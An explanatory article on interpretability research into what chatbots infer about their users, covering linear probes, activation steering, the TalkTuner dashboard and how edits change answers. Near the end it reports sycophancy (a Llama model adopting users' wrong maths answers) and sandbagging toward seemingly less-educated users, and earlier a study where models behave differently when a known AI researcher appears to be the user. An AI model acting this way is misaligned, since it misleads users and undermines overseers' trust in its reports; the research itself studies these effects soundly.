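# Steering what a chatbot has inferred about its user

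## What a chatbot infers about the person it is talking to

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. While the model processes a conversation, it also estimates the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Researchers call this internal representation the user model, and each property in it a user attribute. The user model is a small part of what the language model computes.

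Users explicitly state very little of what a chatbot infers about them. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) uses the term "implicit personalization" for answers that change with demographic cues when the user has never named a demographic group.

A chatbot's guess about its user's gender is easy to see in Portuguese, because speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they are addressing. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT used masculine forms, even when the user asked for help picking clothes for a formal event, until she mentioned that she was thinking of wearing a dress. It then switched to feminine forms. English hides the guess because "you" has no gender, but Viégas and Wattenberg suggest revealing it by telling the chatbot your name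 and asking it to write about you in the third person.

Yan and colleagues tested the effect more systematically by having GPT-4o write matched pairs of dialogues on the same topics. One version contained cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games, and the other had neutral filler in their place. Both ended with the same request for five film recommendations. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five open models they tested, but cues associated with White users did not change any model's recommendations.

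That last result may mean that the models assume by default a user who is close to White. Yan and colleagues did not test this, but *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result consistent with this. Holmov and colleagues averaged the user representations of three models over a large set of conversations. The average decoded as a European man who was middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned. Only the good intentions had high confidence (0.98), and Holmov and colleagues suspect that their collection of chats shaped the other attributes.

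### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream, a term that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The numbers at any one layer are the model's activations. Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open chat model that Meta released in 2023, has 5,120 of them per token at each layer. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

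Those 5,120 numbers can be treated as coordinates, so that each conversation puts the model at some point in a very large space. Suppose the points for conversations with teenagers tend to lie on one side and the points for conversations with pensioners on the other. A linear probe is a simple classifier for finding such a split. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability, such as the probability that the user is over 64. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on conversations where they already know the answer.

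The probe's weights are also a list of 5,120 numbers, so they define the direction in the same space along which the probe's estimate rises fastest. Researchers can measure how far along this direction a conversation lies, or push the activations along it.

Pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction is called steering. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave one of the simplest demonstrations, which needs no probe, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then scaled the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the residual stream while the model processed other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued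 "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." They also steered GPT-2-XL, a small older model, towards the topic of weddings. At the best layer, more than 90% of its completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without steering.

Steering changes only the model's computation as it runs, not its weights, which retraining would change, or the text of the chat, which a new prompt would change. By steering a user attribute, researchers can have the model answer an identically worded question as though a richer, older or less educated person had asked it.

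### Why asking the chatbot is not enough

Asking a chatbot what it thinks of its user would be much simpler, but the chatbot may decline to answer. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 2 Chat 13B on synthetic conversations, in which a language model had played a user with an assigned age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The chatbot declined to guess the user's gender in 88% of conversations, with a stock reply about not making assumptions, and declined to guess socioeconomic status in 37%.

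They then tried three ways of asking. They put the question in the user's message, put it in a system message (the channel developers normally use for instructions), or wrote the start of the chatbot's reply, up to "I think the gender of this user is", and let the chatbot finish the sentence. They compared these with two kinds of probe. A reading probe takes its activations from the end of a similar unfinished sentence added after the conversation. A control probe takes them from the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers. The table gives the share of conversations each method classified correctly.

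| Method | Gender | Socioeconomic status | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in a user message | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Question in a system message | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Chatbot's reply begun for it | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Control probe | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Reading probe | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The plain question scored 0.10 on gender, below the 0.50 expected from random guessing, because refusals counted as wrong answers. Starting the reply for the chatbot greatly improved accuracy on gender but reduced it on education, and even then the model sometimes finished the sentence with "neutral", "not specified" or blank space.

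Chen and colleagues also used the logit lens to find where the answer was lost. The logit lens converts an intermediate layer's activations directly into a next-word prediction, skipping the later layers. In the refusal they show, the intermediate layers already predicted the user's gender correctly, and the last two layers replaced that prediction with the refusal. They give only this one example and don't report how often the same thing happens. But the logit lens needs no trained classifier, so the example is useful evidence alongside the probe scores.

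Even when a chatbot doesn't refuse to say what it has inferred about its user, its answer may be unreliable. Chatbots often give convincing but wrong explanations of their own answers, and more recent models frequently don't mention the user in their reasoning. In a 2026 study with the research organisation Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models the same tasks under different user names and affiliations. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, 22 of 24 models reported less confidence that they would act as they had just said they would. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence dropped by 5 percentage points. Yet in the main experiment on Claude models, the written reasoning mentioned who the user was in under 1% of trials. The study covered recognised individuals rather than demographic groups, and it measured behaviour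 without examining activations. Still, it suggests that reading a model's stated reasoning would be a poor substitute for examining its activations.

The probes' scores are less impressive than they look, however. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the same synthetic conversations using only single words, pairs of words and short strings of characters, with no language model involved. It scored 0.98 on age, 0.92 on gender, 0.97 on education and 0.96 on socioeconomic status. The reading probes do no better, within the margin of error, and every control probe does slightly worse. The instructions for generating the conversations asked for the user's attribute to show, so any classifier could find it in the text. Some of the signal was also unrelated to the user. When Garg trained the wording classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written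 by Llama 2 Chat, its scores fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, depending on the attribute.

Chen and colleagues argued that their probes detected more than surface features of the text, because accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the later ones. That argument seems weak to me, since later layers could simply make the same verbal cues easier for a linear classifier to separate.

Their better evidence is a test on comments by 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. They fed the model five comments from each user and applied the probes without further training. The reading probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, where guessing would give 0.5, and the control probe reached 0.70. Garg's comparison covers only the synthetic conversations, so it is unclear how well wording alone would predict gender in the Reddit comments. Garg concludes only that these accuracy figures cannot establish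 that there is a user model, and leaves open whether one exists.

Accuracy may be the wrong way to judge a probe. Holmov and colleagues point out that a user model has no outside ground truth, because what matters is who the model takes the user to be, which can differ from who the user is. For example, one man who tried the system that Chen and colleagues built kept getting suggestions for dresses. The probe classified him as a woman, which matched the chatbot's inference even though it was wrong about him. A better test of a probe is therefore whether editing the activations along its direction changes the chatbot's answers.

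### From a proposal to a working dashboard

The idea of showing users these inferences comes from the 2023 essay by Viégas and Wattenberg, both at Harvard. They argued that chatbots should have instruments, just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers. They proposed two readouts beside the chat, one for the user model and one for what they called the system model. The system model is the network's representation of itself, including whether it is currently writing fiction or reporting facts. The user model readout would be useful, in their view, because a 53-year-old in London would want to know if the chatbot was giving her fashion advice meant for a teenager in Cleveland.

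Viégas and Wattenberg expected the user model to hold judgements as well as facts. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently told someone "You have not been a good user", and they thought a hostile assessment like that deserved a warning light. They judged the readout worth having despite its drawbacks. A programmer might not enjoy seeing the system's estimate of their skill, automated guesses about gender cause their own problems, and a malicious user could watch the readout while pushing the chatbot towards bad behaviour. They called the whole argument "tentative and untested". They had not yet run any user studies and had no specific evidence that any large system contained a user model.

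Tools for doing this appeared the same year, including activation addition, the "Love" minus "Hate" method. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) offered a broader set of methods for reading and controlling concepts inside a model, such as honesty, emotion and bias. To find a concept, the researchers show the model many examples in which the concept varies, collect the activations and fit a linear model to them. They can then push the activations along the direction they find. Making a model more honest in this way raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, by 18.1 percentage points over the unmodified model.

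In 2024 Chen and colleagues, a Harvard group with Viégas and Wattenberg as its senior members, built a prototype called TalkTuner. Next to the conversation, it displays four user attributes read from Llama 2 Chat 13B and lets the user change them. Nineteen people tried it. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Harvard's centre for the study of the internet and society, Viégas and Wattenberg want to expose bias and also to find out whether the controls help people question, correct and experiment with the system.

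Llama 2 is now several generations old, and later work covers newer models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Phi-4. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) searches for the user model in individual neurons. This research examines what happens to a chatbot's answers when someone edits its inference about the user, and whether the edit itself causes the change. It also examines what happens when users can see the inference and correct it.

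## How an inferred attribute is located and edited

Chat logs are rarely labeled with the user's age or income, so Chen and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations. They generated 13,900, with either GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 Chat simulating the user. Garg used between 2,900 and 4,500 of these for each attribute.

The weakness Garg found in the accuracy figures matters for editing too. If GPT-3.5 tends to write low-income users as people who ask about coupons, the direction for low income may partly represent coupons. Garg suggests a proper test would need conversations whose wording gives no clue to the attribute.

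Chen and colleagues first included non-binary as a gender, but removed it after finding numerous problems in the role-played conversations and in the classifiers trained on them, including confusion between non-binary identity and sexual orientation. The gender probes therefore cover only male and female. They will place a non-binary user somewhere between the two, and no edit with them can correct that.

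### Two probes for the same attribute

Chen and colleagues divided age into four values (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), education and socioeconomic status into three each, and gender into two. Each value has its own probe, which learns to tell that value from all the others, an arrangement that statisticians call one-versus-rest. The probe for upper socioeconomic status, for example, separates upper-class users from lower-class and middle-class users taken together. It calculates

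p = sigmoid(x·θ)

Here x is one token's activations at one layer, θ is the probe's weights, and x·θ is the sum of their products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any sum z into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive sum gives nearly 1, and a large negative sum gives nearly 0. Chen and colleagues trained a separate set of probes for each layer because a direction found at one layer may not mean the same thing at another.

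Each value has its own direction, so adding the "upper" direction is not quite the same edit as subtracting the "lower" one. The probabilities for an attribute's values also don't have to add up to 1.

The researchers used the activations of the last token, since a token's activations can draw on all the text before it but none after it. For the reading probe, this is the end of the added sentence "I think the [attribute] of this user is", where the model is about to name the attribute. For the control probe, it is the end of the user's message, where the model is about to begin its answer.

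The reading probe performed much better than the control probe on the Reddit comments, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants to know what a chatbot has inferred.

### Adding the direction to the activations

Llama 2 Chat 13B has 40 layers, and Chen and colleagues edit ten of them, layers 20 to 29. At each of these layers they take the activations x of the last input token and replace them with

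x + Nθ

where θ comes from the control probe for the value they want and N, the steering strength, is 8. The model then carries on computing from the shifted numbers and produces one token of its answer. That token joins the input and becomes the new last token, so they edit its activations in the same way, and they repeat this until the answer ends.

A made-up model with two activations instead of 5,120 shows the arithmetic. Suppose x = (1.0, −0.5) and the probe's weights are θ = (0.6, 0.8). Then x·θ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the probe's reading is the sigmoid of 0.2, which is 0.55, close to the midpoint of 0.5. An edit with N = 8 adds 8θ = (4.8, 6.4) to x, giving (5.8, 5.9). Now x·θ is 3.48 + 4.72 = 8.2, and the reading is 0.9997.

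The weights in this example have length 1 (0.36 + 0.64 = 1), so the edit adds exactly N to the sum. The table shows the same starting point edited at several strengths. The last column divides each point by its length because the model does something similar.

| N | Edited activations | Probe's reading | Activations rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.55 | (0.89, −0.45) |
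| 2 | (2.2, 1.1) | 0.90 | (0.89, 0.45) |
| 4 | (3.4, 2.7) | 0.985 | (0.78, 0.62) |
| 8 | (5.8, 5.9) | 0.9997 | (0.70, 0.71) |
| 16 | (10.6, 12.3) | 0.9999999 | (0.65, 0.76) |

Raising N from 8 to 16 changes the reading by less than 0.0003, because a probability cannot rise above 1. But it moves the activations another 8 units, and the later layers compute from the activations, not from the probe's reading, so the output can keep changing after the reading has levelled off. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of gradual change when they raised N for upper socioeconomic status, and Llama 2 Chat recommended increasingly expensive cars and New York apartments. A reading of 0.9997 shows that the edit has passed the probe's threshold by a wide margin, but not whether the chatbot now treats the user as rich, or how rich.

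Llama models rescale a token's activations to a standard size before each step of computation, so the point's direction is roughly all that matters. The last column shows that as N grows, this direction gets closer to θ, (0.6, 0.8), wherever the point started, so what the user wrote matters less and less.

### Why the better reader is the worse editor

Edits with the control probe nevertheless change the chatbot's answers more reliably than edits with the reading probe. Zou and colleagues had noticed something similar with a model's representation of itself. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations.

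The reading probe is trained only on activations from the end of an unfinished sentence about the user, which does not occur in an ordinary chat. When the model is answering, the activations at the end of the user's message lie in a different part of the space, where the probe's direction may no longer track the attribute.

Their other explanation is the variety of tasks. After "I think the gender of this user is", the model always has to fill in a word. After a user's message, it may be about to plan a holiday, explain a tax form or suggest a present. A direction that separates men from women across all of these tasks is more likely to affect answers in general. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because the control probe's training data differs from the reading probe's in both respects. A probe trained at the end of the user's message, but on conversations that all end with the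 same request, would help distinguish them.

A more basic reason is that a classifier's weights reflect how reliably each activation separates the classes, while an editor needs to know how much the classes differ on each activation. Suppose that rich and poor users differ by 1 unit on each of two activations, and that among users of the same class the first activation has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25. The best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, so it gives the first activation a weight of 1/4 and the second, which is the much more reliable clue, a weight of 4. But an editor who pushes along these weights changes the second activation sixteen times as much as the first, although real rich and poor users differ equally on both.

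The alternative is to push along the mean difference, the average activations of one group minus those of the other. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the two, along with a range of directions between them, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. It tested each direction at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount, since otherwise a direction could seem more effective only because the edit was stronger.

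In all six combinations of model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the direction that read the concept best was. The best reading directions ranked a random example with the concept above a random one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best reading direction moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

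Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions from a formula instead of training probes, and they did not test user attributes. Their result still bears on the control probe, which is also a classifier. Its weights serve to tell classes apart, even when it is moved to a better token. A plain mean difference might edit socioeconomic status better. Holmov and colleagues use this method for user attributes in newer models, subtracting the average for the current value (say, middle income) from the average for the one they want.

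Steering with the mean difference doesn't always work, though. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The mean difference between the two sets separated them perfectly, but when the researchers added it to the activations to make the model admit that it didn't know, the model made up more answers. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how Llama 3.1 8B resolves conflicting instructions, reports a similar result. The mean difference gave the strongest separation, but it reached only 0.156 on the measure of control and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes reached 0.530.

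Galeone and colleagues' results suggest why a direction that reads a distinction well may not control behaviour. They built a second direction from the model's output vocabulary, and it also told real things from invented ones almost perfectly, though it was nearly at right angles to the first. Many directions can read the same distinction, and most of them may have no effect on behaviour. The same problem probably affects user attributes. Each of Chen and colleagues' probes has 5,120 weights but was trained on at most about 4,500 conversations, so many different directions would classify the training set equally well. Galeone and colleagues had hoped that the angle between a reading direction and a controlling one would predict which behaviours can be steered, but it didn't, so the only test is to try the edit.

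An attribute can also be readable from a model's internals yet have little effect on its answer. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, gave Mistral 7B the identities of 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29, and asked it to predict their answers to Pew opinion surveys. The distances between groups in the model's internal representations largely matched the differences between their real opinions. Yet swapping one identity in the prompt for another moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. This result may not carry over to users, because the model was imitating these groups rather than answering them. But *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found something similar for users. Changing the user's stated gender or race shifted the models' internal estimate of the user's expertise but hardly changed the reading level of the models'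 answers, while socioeconomic status affected both.

### Choosing how hard to push

Whether a steering strength of 8 is large or small depends on the size of the activations, which differs greatly between models and also changes from layer to layer. Sadeghi and Becker found that activations varied within a group by about 0.01 per dimension in Llama 3.1 8B and by 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so a strength of 8 that overwhelms one model could have no noticeable effect on another. For this reason, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of the current activations' length, so that 0.1 is the same relative size in every model and layer.

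Chen and colleagues' edit also adds up to more than 8, because each layer adds its result to the residual stream. A push at layer 20 is still there at layer 29, together with the nine pushes after it. If the directions have length 1, as in the example, and are similar from layer to layer, the total is closer to 80.

The effects of increasing the steering strength are now fairly well understood. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives them for a simplified language model and tests the predictions on eleven real ones, using mean differences for concepts such as joy and evil. As the strength increases, the concept's frequency in the output rises along an S-shaped curve, but the probability of most individual words rises to a peak and then falls as a handful of words come to dominate. At very high strengths the output no longer depends on the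 prompt, which is the end point of the last column in the table above.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, in their simplified model, steering always makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. At small strengths the damage grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the damage. Measurements on real models showed the same pattern at small strengths. This suggests that small edits do little damage, and that it's worth using the smallest one that works. They recommend first finding the strength at which the text starts to break down, then searching below it for the setting that shows the concept most clearly within a fixed limit on lost quality.

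The best strength differs from prompt to prompt. A user who has mentioned her pension needs a smaller push towards "older adult" than one who has given no clue, but a fixed N gives both the same push. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, tried to solve this by calculating the strength separately for each token and layer. They collected activations from prompts where the target behaviour occurs naturally and measured how far these usually fall from their average. They then pushed as hard as they could without leaving the region that holds 95% of those activations.

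Averaged over three tasks with free-form answers, a method that adjusts the edit's strength as the model writes corrected 64% of the answers in which Llama 3.1 8B had not shown the wanted behaviour, against 33% and 36% for two fixed strengths. The text was slightly less fluent than with the fixed strengths. The worst breakdowns came from another method that also adjusts its strength but pushed harder on average. In one case with Gemma 2 2B, it produced little more than the word "here" repeated. Vogels and colleagues attribute the breakdowns to strong edits building up over many tokens, which they think matters little when a model produces only one token. Chen and colleagues' edit is the riskier kind because it is applied at every token of the answer, across ten layers.

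Broken text can also distort the measurements. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, 98.3% of the answers at one setting were repetition loops, yet that setting scored 0.276 on the measure of control, which could look like a modest success. Testing an edit to a user attribute by counting expensive suggestions or simple words could lead to the same mistake, so someone has to read the answers. The newer Qwen3.6 27B also gave less coherent answers as a uniform push grew stronger, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

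### Traits steer more easily than identities

Some targets are hard to steer towards at any strength. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, from personality traits to famous people, by adding mean differences at a single layer. They had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it showed the target. They compared steering with telling the model in the prompt what to be.

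| Target | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. For example, it can make an answer more anxious, but it won't make the model recall what Marie Curie discovered. The score for personality traits needs some caution, because they also report that these traits peaked lower than stock characters and faded sooner as steering strength rose. The poor result for public figures is consistent throughout the paper.

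They steered the persona the model adopted, whereas Chen and colleagues steer what the model infers about the user. The closest comparison is probably with the traits, since "older adult" and "lower class" are broad categories that a model can respond to by changing its tone and assumptions. A precise identity, such as a retired nurse in Leeds, would require specific knowledge, unlike any of the four attributes in TalkTuner.

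Steering also reduced the quality of the responses. Over all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and relevance to the question fell from around 80 to 44.0. These averages seem to include strengths that were plainly too high, so a well-chosen strength should do better. Bas and Novak also tested whether the distance between the positive and negative examples could predict which targets would steer well, but it had almost no correlation with success (−0.045). Collecting more examples was more useful, because directions built from larger sets allowed stronger steering before the text became incoherent.

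### Attributes that move together

Chen and colleagues treat age, gender, education and socioeconomic status as four separate settings, with separate conversations, probes and edits, but nothing requires a model to represent them separately. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that θ = (0.6, 0.8) is the direction for upper socioeconomic status and that a probe for college education has the weights (1, 0). Editing socioeconomic status with N = 8 also raises the education probe's output from sigmoid(1.0) = 0.73 to sigmoid(5.8) = 0.997.

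The overlap can come from the training conversations. A model told to play an upper-class user will often write an educated one, so the probe for class also picks up signs of education. The overlap can also come from the language model being steered. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* found that a user's age and education shifted the internal estimate of expertise in every model tested. Editing age may therefore change how much the chatbot explains by shifting its estimate of the user's expertise. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that steering in general can also move concepts that share part of their representation with the target.

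One remedy is to remove θ's component along the education direction. This leaves (0, 0.8), and a push of 8 along that moves the point to (1.0, 5.9). The education probe's output stays at 0.73, and the class probe's is 0.995, nearly as high as before. In a real model, though, this protects only the probe's estimate of education, and the model may use a different direction from the probe's.

It is also unclear how separate the attributes should be. Steering very strongly towards "child" in a conversation about a doctoral thesis, while holding education fixed, produces a combination of attributes that rarely if ever appears in the training data. Letting the attributes change together would keep the activations closer to those that occur in training, but then a user who corrects the chatbot about her age may also change what it infers about her schooling.

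## What changes in the answers

Chen and colleagues published paired answers from Llama 2 Chat 13B, a 2023 model, to questions about outdoor activities, meals, first-date outfits, hairstyles, clothes shops, cars, the central dogma of biology, and supply and demand. In each pair the question is the same and only one user attribute differs. The edits changed what the chatbot recommended, how much its suggestions cost, its tone and its factual content. Some changes adapt the answer in ways a user might welcome, others remove options, and a few make the answer false.

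### Recommendations

Changes in clothing advice are the easiest to spot. When Chen and colleagues set the chatbot's inference about the user's gender to male and had it answer again, it recommended more masculine clothing. Most people asking what to wear on a first date would want an answer that fits their gender. An answer that covered both suits and dresses would be largely useless to any one reader.

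A wrong guess about gender is also easy to catch. The man who kept getting suggestions for dresses could see that something was wrong. A wrong guess is harder to catch in answers about clothes shops or outdoor activities, because a list of cheap shops looks reasonable. A reader can't tell that the chatbot would have named other shops if it had taken her for a richer woman.

With the user set to lower class, the answer to the question about cars narrowed so far that it named no brands. A buyer with little money still has to choose a make, and a bad choice will hurt her more than it would hurt a rich buyer. If the chatbot had been adapting to her budget, it would have named some inexpensive makes.

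In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues argue that bias and personalization are often hard to tell apart in recommendations, and that chatbots should disclose when a user's identity has influenced a recommendation. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) offers one way to distinguish them. It found, without any steering, that the price level of the venues models suggest varies with the user's income. Sending a richer user to a pricier venue may serve that user well. Such tailoring becomes bias when the model's expectations about people like the user persist regardless of what the user can afford. The car answer counts as bias by this test, because a small budget is no reason to leave out the cheap brands.

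### Prices

Chen and colleagues went beyond single pairs of answers and plotted the prices of the New York apartments and cars that Llama 2 Chat suggested. The prices rose gradually with N for upper socioeconomic status.

The gradual rise is interesting because the probe's training labels didn't rank upper-class users by wealth. One explanation is that the model represents wealth as a matter of degree and the probe's direction happens to align with that representation.

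A less interesting explanation is that the edit changes only how often the model gives one of two stock answers. Suppose a model suggests either a $2,000 apartment or a $6,000 one, and raising N increases the chance of the expensive one from 10% to 90%. The average suggestion then rises smoothly from $2,400 to $5,600, although the model never suggests a price in that range. Looking at the spread of prices at each strength, not only the average, would distinguish the two explanations.

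The direction might also represent expensive things rather than a rich user. In a public talk, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) described a related experiment. They took car brands ranging in average price from Kia to Rolls-Royce and put each into two sentences. In one, the user owned the car ("I have a Rolls-Royce car"), and in the other, it belonged to a friend of someone called George. A probe that reacted only to the brand name would give the same reading for both. Viégas and Wattenberg concluded that the probe's reading reflected the user and not merely the words.

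That experiment examined what changes the probe's reading. Adding the probe's weights to the activations could still make the chatbot more likely to mention luxury goods in general, rather than make it believe the user is rich. Asking for a present for a friend with a $30 limit would distinguish the two effects. A chatbot that only believed the user was rich should keep to the limit, while one pushed towards expensive things might not.

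All of these prices are suggestions, since Llama 2 Chat wasn't selling anything. The edit changed which apartments and cars it mentioned, not what a landlord or dealer would charge for them. The results therefore don't show price discrimination, which means charging people different prices for the same thing. To test for that, researchers would have to ask for the price of one named apartment at every setting.

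The difference could shrink if a seller ran the chatbot. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) quotes the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain on a car dealership whose AI sales assistant chats with a buyer. He writes that by the end of the conversation, the model may have a firm and possibly accurate estimate of how much the buyer is ready to spend. A dealer with that estimate could show her more expensive cars, which is the effect Chen and colleagues measured, or hold out for a higher price on the car she already wants.

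In 2025 the Harvard group extended the work to several open models in *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues). They edited the user model while the chatbots answered 120 requests, and the edits affected the answers of every chatbot they tested. The prices of suggested items again rose step by step as they raised the user's inferred socioeconomic status, so the gradual rise is probably not specific to Llama 2 Chat.

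### Tone and explanations

The edits also changed how the chatbot addressed the user. Depending on the setting, Llama 2 Chat used a formal "Good day to you, sir/madam", emojis, or baby talk.

Tone can't be true or false, so it is harder to say when a change in it is a mistake. A child might enjoy emojis and baby talk, but an adult mistaken for a child would find them insulting, and so might an adult who really did leave school early. The formal greeting is less of a problem, since at worst it sounds stiff.

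In explanations, the simpler style also affects what the user learns. When Chen and colleagues asked about the central dogma of biology with education set to "some schooling", the lowest of three levels, the chatbot described DNA as a "special book". The comparison is fair because DNA stores instructions, but the central dogma is about where that information goes. Cells copy it from DNA into RNA and use the RNA to build proteins, and it doesn't flow back out of the proteins. An explanation that relied too heavily on the book comparison would miss the point of the question.

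The question also contains a clue about the person asking. Someone who knows the phrase "central dogma" has probably met it in a biology course and may need the textbook version for an exam. An unedited model can use that clue, but strong steering towards "some schooling" can outweigh it.

Age had a similar effect on advice about food. When the user was set to older adult, the chatbot's answer included foods for people with diabetes. Diabetes is more common in old age, so the advice would be useful to some older people and irrelevant to many others. It also depends on two guesses, because the model infers the user's age from the conversation and then a health risk from the age. Introducing the advice with "if you have diabetes" would help the same people without assuming anything about the user.

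### False statements

In the most striking pair, the two answers contradict each other on a fact. A user who lives in Boston asks for the best way to get to Hawaii for a vacation. Viégas and Wattenberg showed part of the answer at two settings of socioeconomic status.

| | Middle status | Low status |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Great choice!", with a smiling emoji | "Hey there!" |
| Direct flights | Plenty of airlines offer "direct or connecting flights" | "Unfortunately, there are no direct flights" |
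| Airlines named | Hawaiian, Alaska and Delta | None |
| Layovers | No cities named | Los Angeles, San Francisco or Seattle |
| Where to look | The airlines' websites or Expedia | Expedia, Orbitz or the airlines' websites, to check prices |

Both answers recommend flying. The low-status answer is more useful in one respect, because it tells the traveller where she might change planes. It also mentions prices, which the other doesn't. These are reasonable adjustments for someone on a budget.

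The chatbot's claim that there were no direct flights was false when Viégas and Wattenberg presented it in October 2024. Hawaiian Airlines flew nonstop between Boston and Honolulu from 2019 until November 2025, according to CBS News' *No more Boston to Hawaii nonstop flights?* The chatbot could have adapted its answer honestly by mentioning the nonstop flight and adding that a connecting one might cost less.

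Wrongly telling a user that there are no direct flights is also a worse error than the vagueness of the middle-status answer, because it gives them no reason to look for one. The middle-status answer doesn't specify which of the three airlines flies direct, but a traveller can find out by checking their websites. People who tried the dashboard noticed a related change when a suggested trip to the Maldives became shorter, but they could at least reject that suggestion.

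The edit may have suppressed something the model had learned, or it may have changed a guess, so it would go too far to call the low-status answer a lie. The middle-status answer, "Direct or connecting flights", is weak evidence that the model had learned that the Boston route existed, because the phrase would fit almost any two large cities. Asking the unedited model many times whether anyone flies nonstop from Boston to Honolulu would help to show whether it had. Wattenberg described the general problem to Weaver as a system that gives opposite answers depending solely on who the user is, which he called both effective and problematic.

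*Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a larger experiment on the same Llama 2 model. It used 1,000 grade-school maths problems, whose answers a computer can check. In each conversation, the user asks a problem, the chatbot answers correctly, and the user confidently insists on a wrong answer.

In one problem, 3 and then 4 of 16 eggs are used up, and the remaining 9 sell for $2 each, for a total of $18. The user insists on $22, which would require selling 11 eggs, but no reading of the problem leaves 11. The post's author then steered what the chatbot had inferred about the user's education and counted how often it accepted the wrong answer.

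| Edit | Chatbot adopts the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Towards "educated" | 97% |
| None | 62% |
| Towards "uneducated" | 39% |

Pushing the activations in a random direction made no difference, so disturbing the model was not enough to cause the change. Here the supposedly educated user got the worse answers, while in the Hawaii pair the poorer user got the answer with the error.

Several readers objected that deferring to an educated user is sensible. One said that a coding assistant should likewise accept corrections from an expert programmer but not from a beginner. Another pointed out that simple sums may have been hard for Llama 2, in which case an expert's opinion would be strong evidence. The post's author replied that the user gives only a number, with no argument, and that the chatbot had already worked out the sum correctly. The author also took the chatbot's shorter answers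 in the educated condition as a sign that it wasn't rechecking its work. That inference is weak, because agreeing takes fewer words than defending a calculation.

In the second test, the chatbot was wrong and the user was right. The chatbot almost always accepted the correction from a user it took to be educated, and accepted it less often from one it took to be uneducated. Together, the two tests weaken the case for deferring to educated users. A chatbot that accepts nearly every correction from an educated user, right or wrong, is only repeating that user's answer. An uneducated user who has spotted a real mistake has to argue harder to have it fixed.

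Viégas and Wattenberg mentioned in their talk that Anthropic researchers had already described related behaviour in unedited models. Those researchers used "sycophancy" for telling users what they wanted to hear and "sandbagging" for giving lazier answers to users who seemed less educated. Steering adds evidence that a single estimate the model makes about the user can shift how readily it gives in to them.

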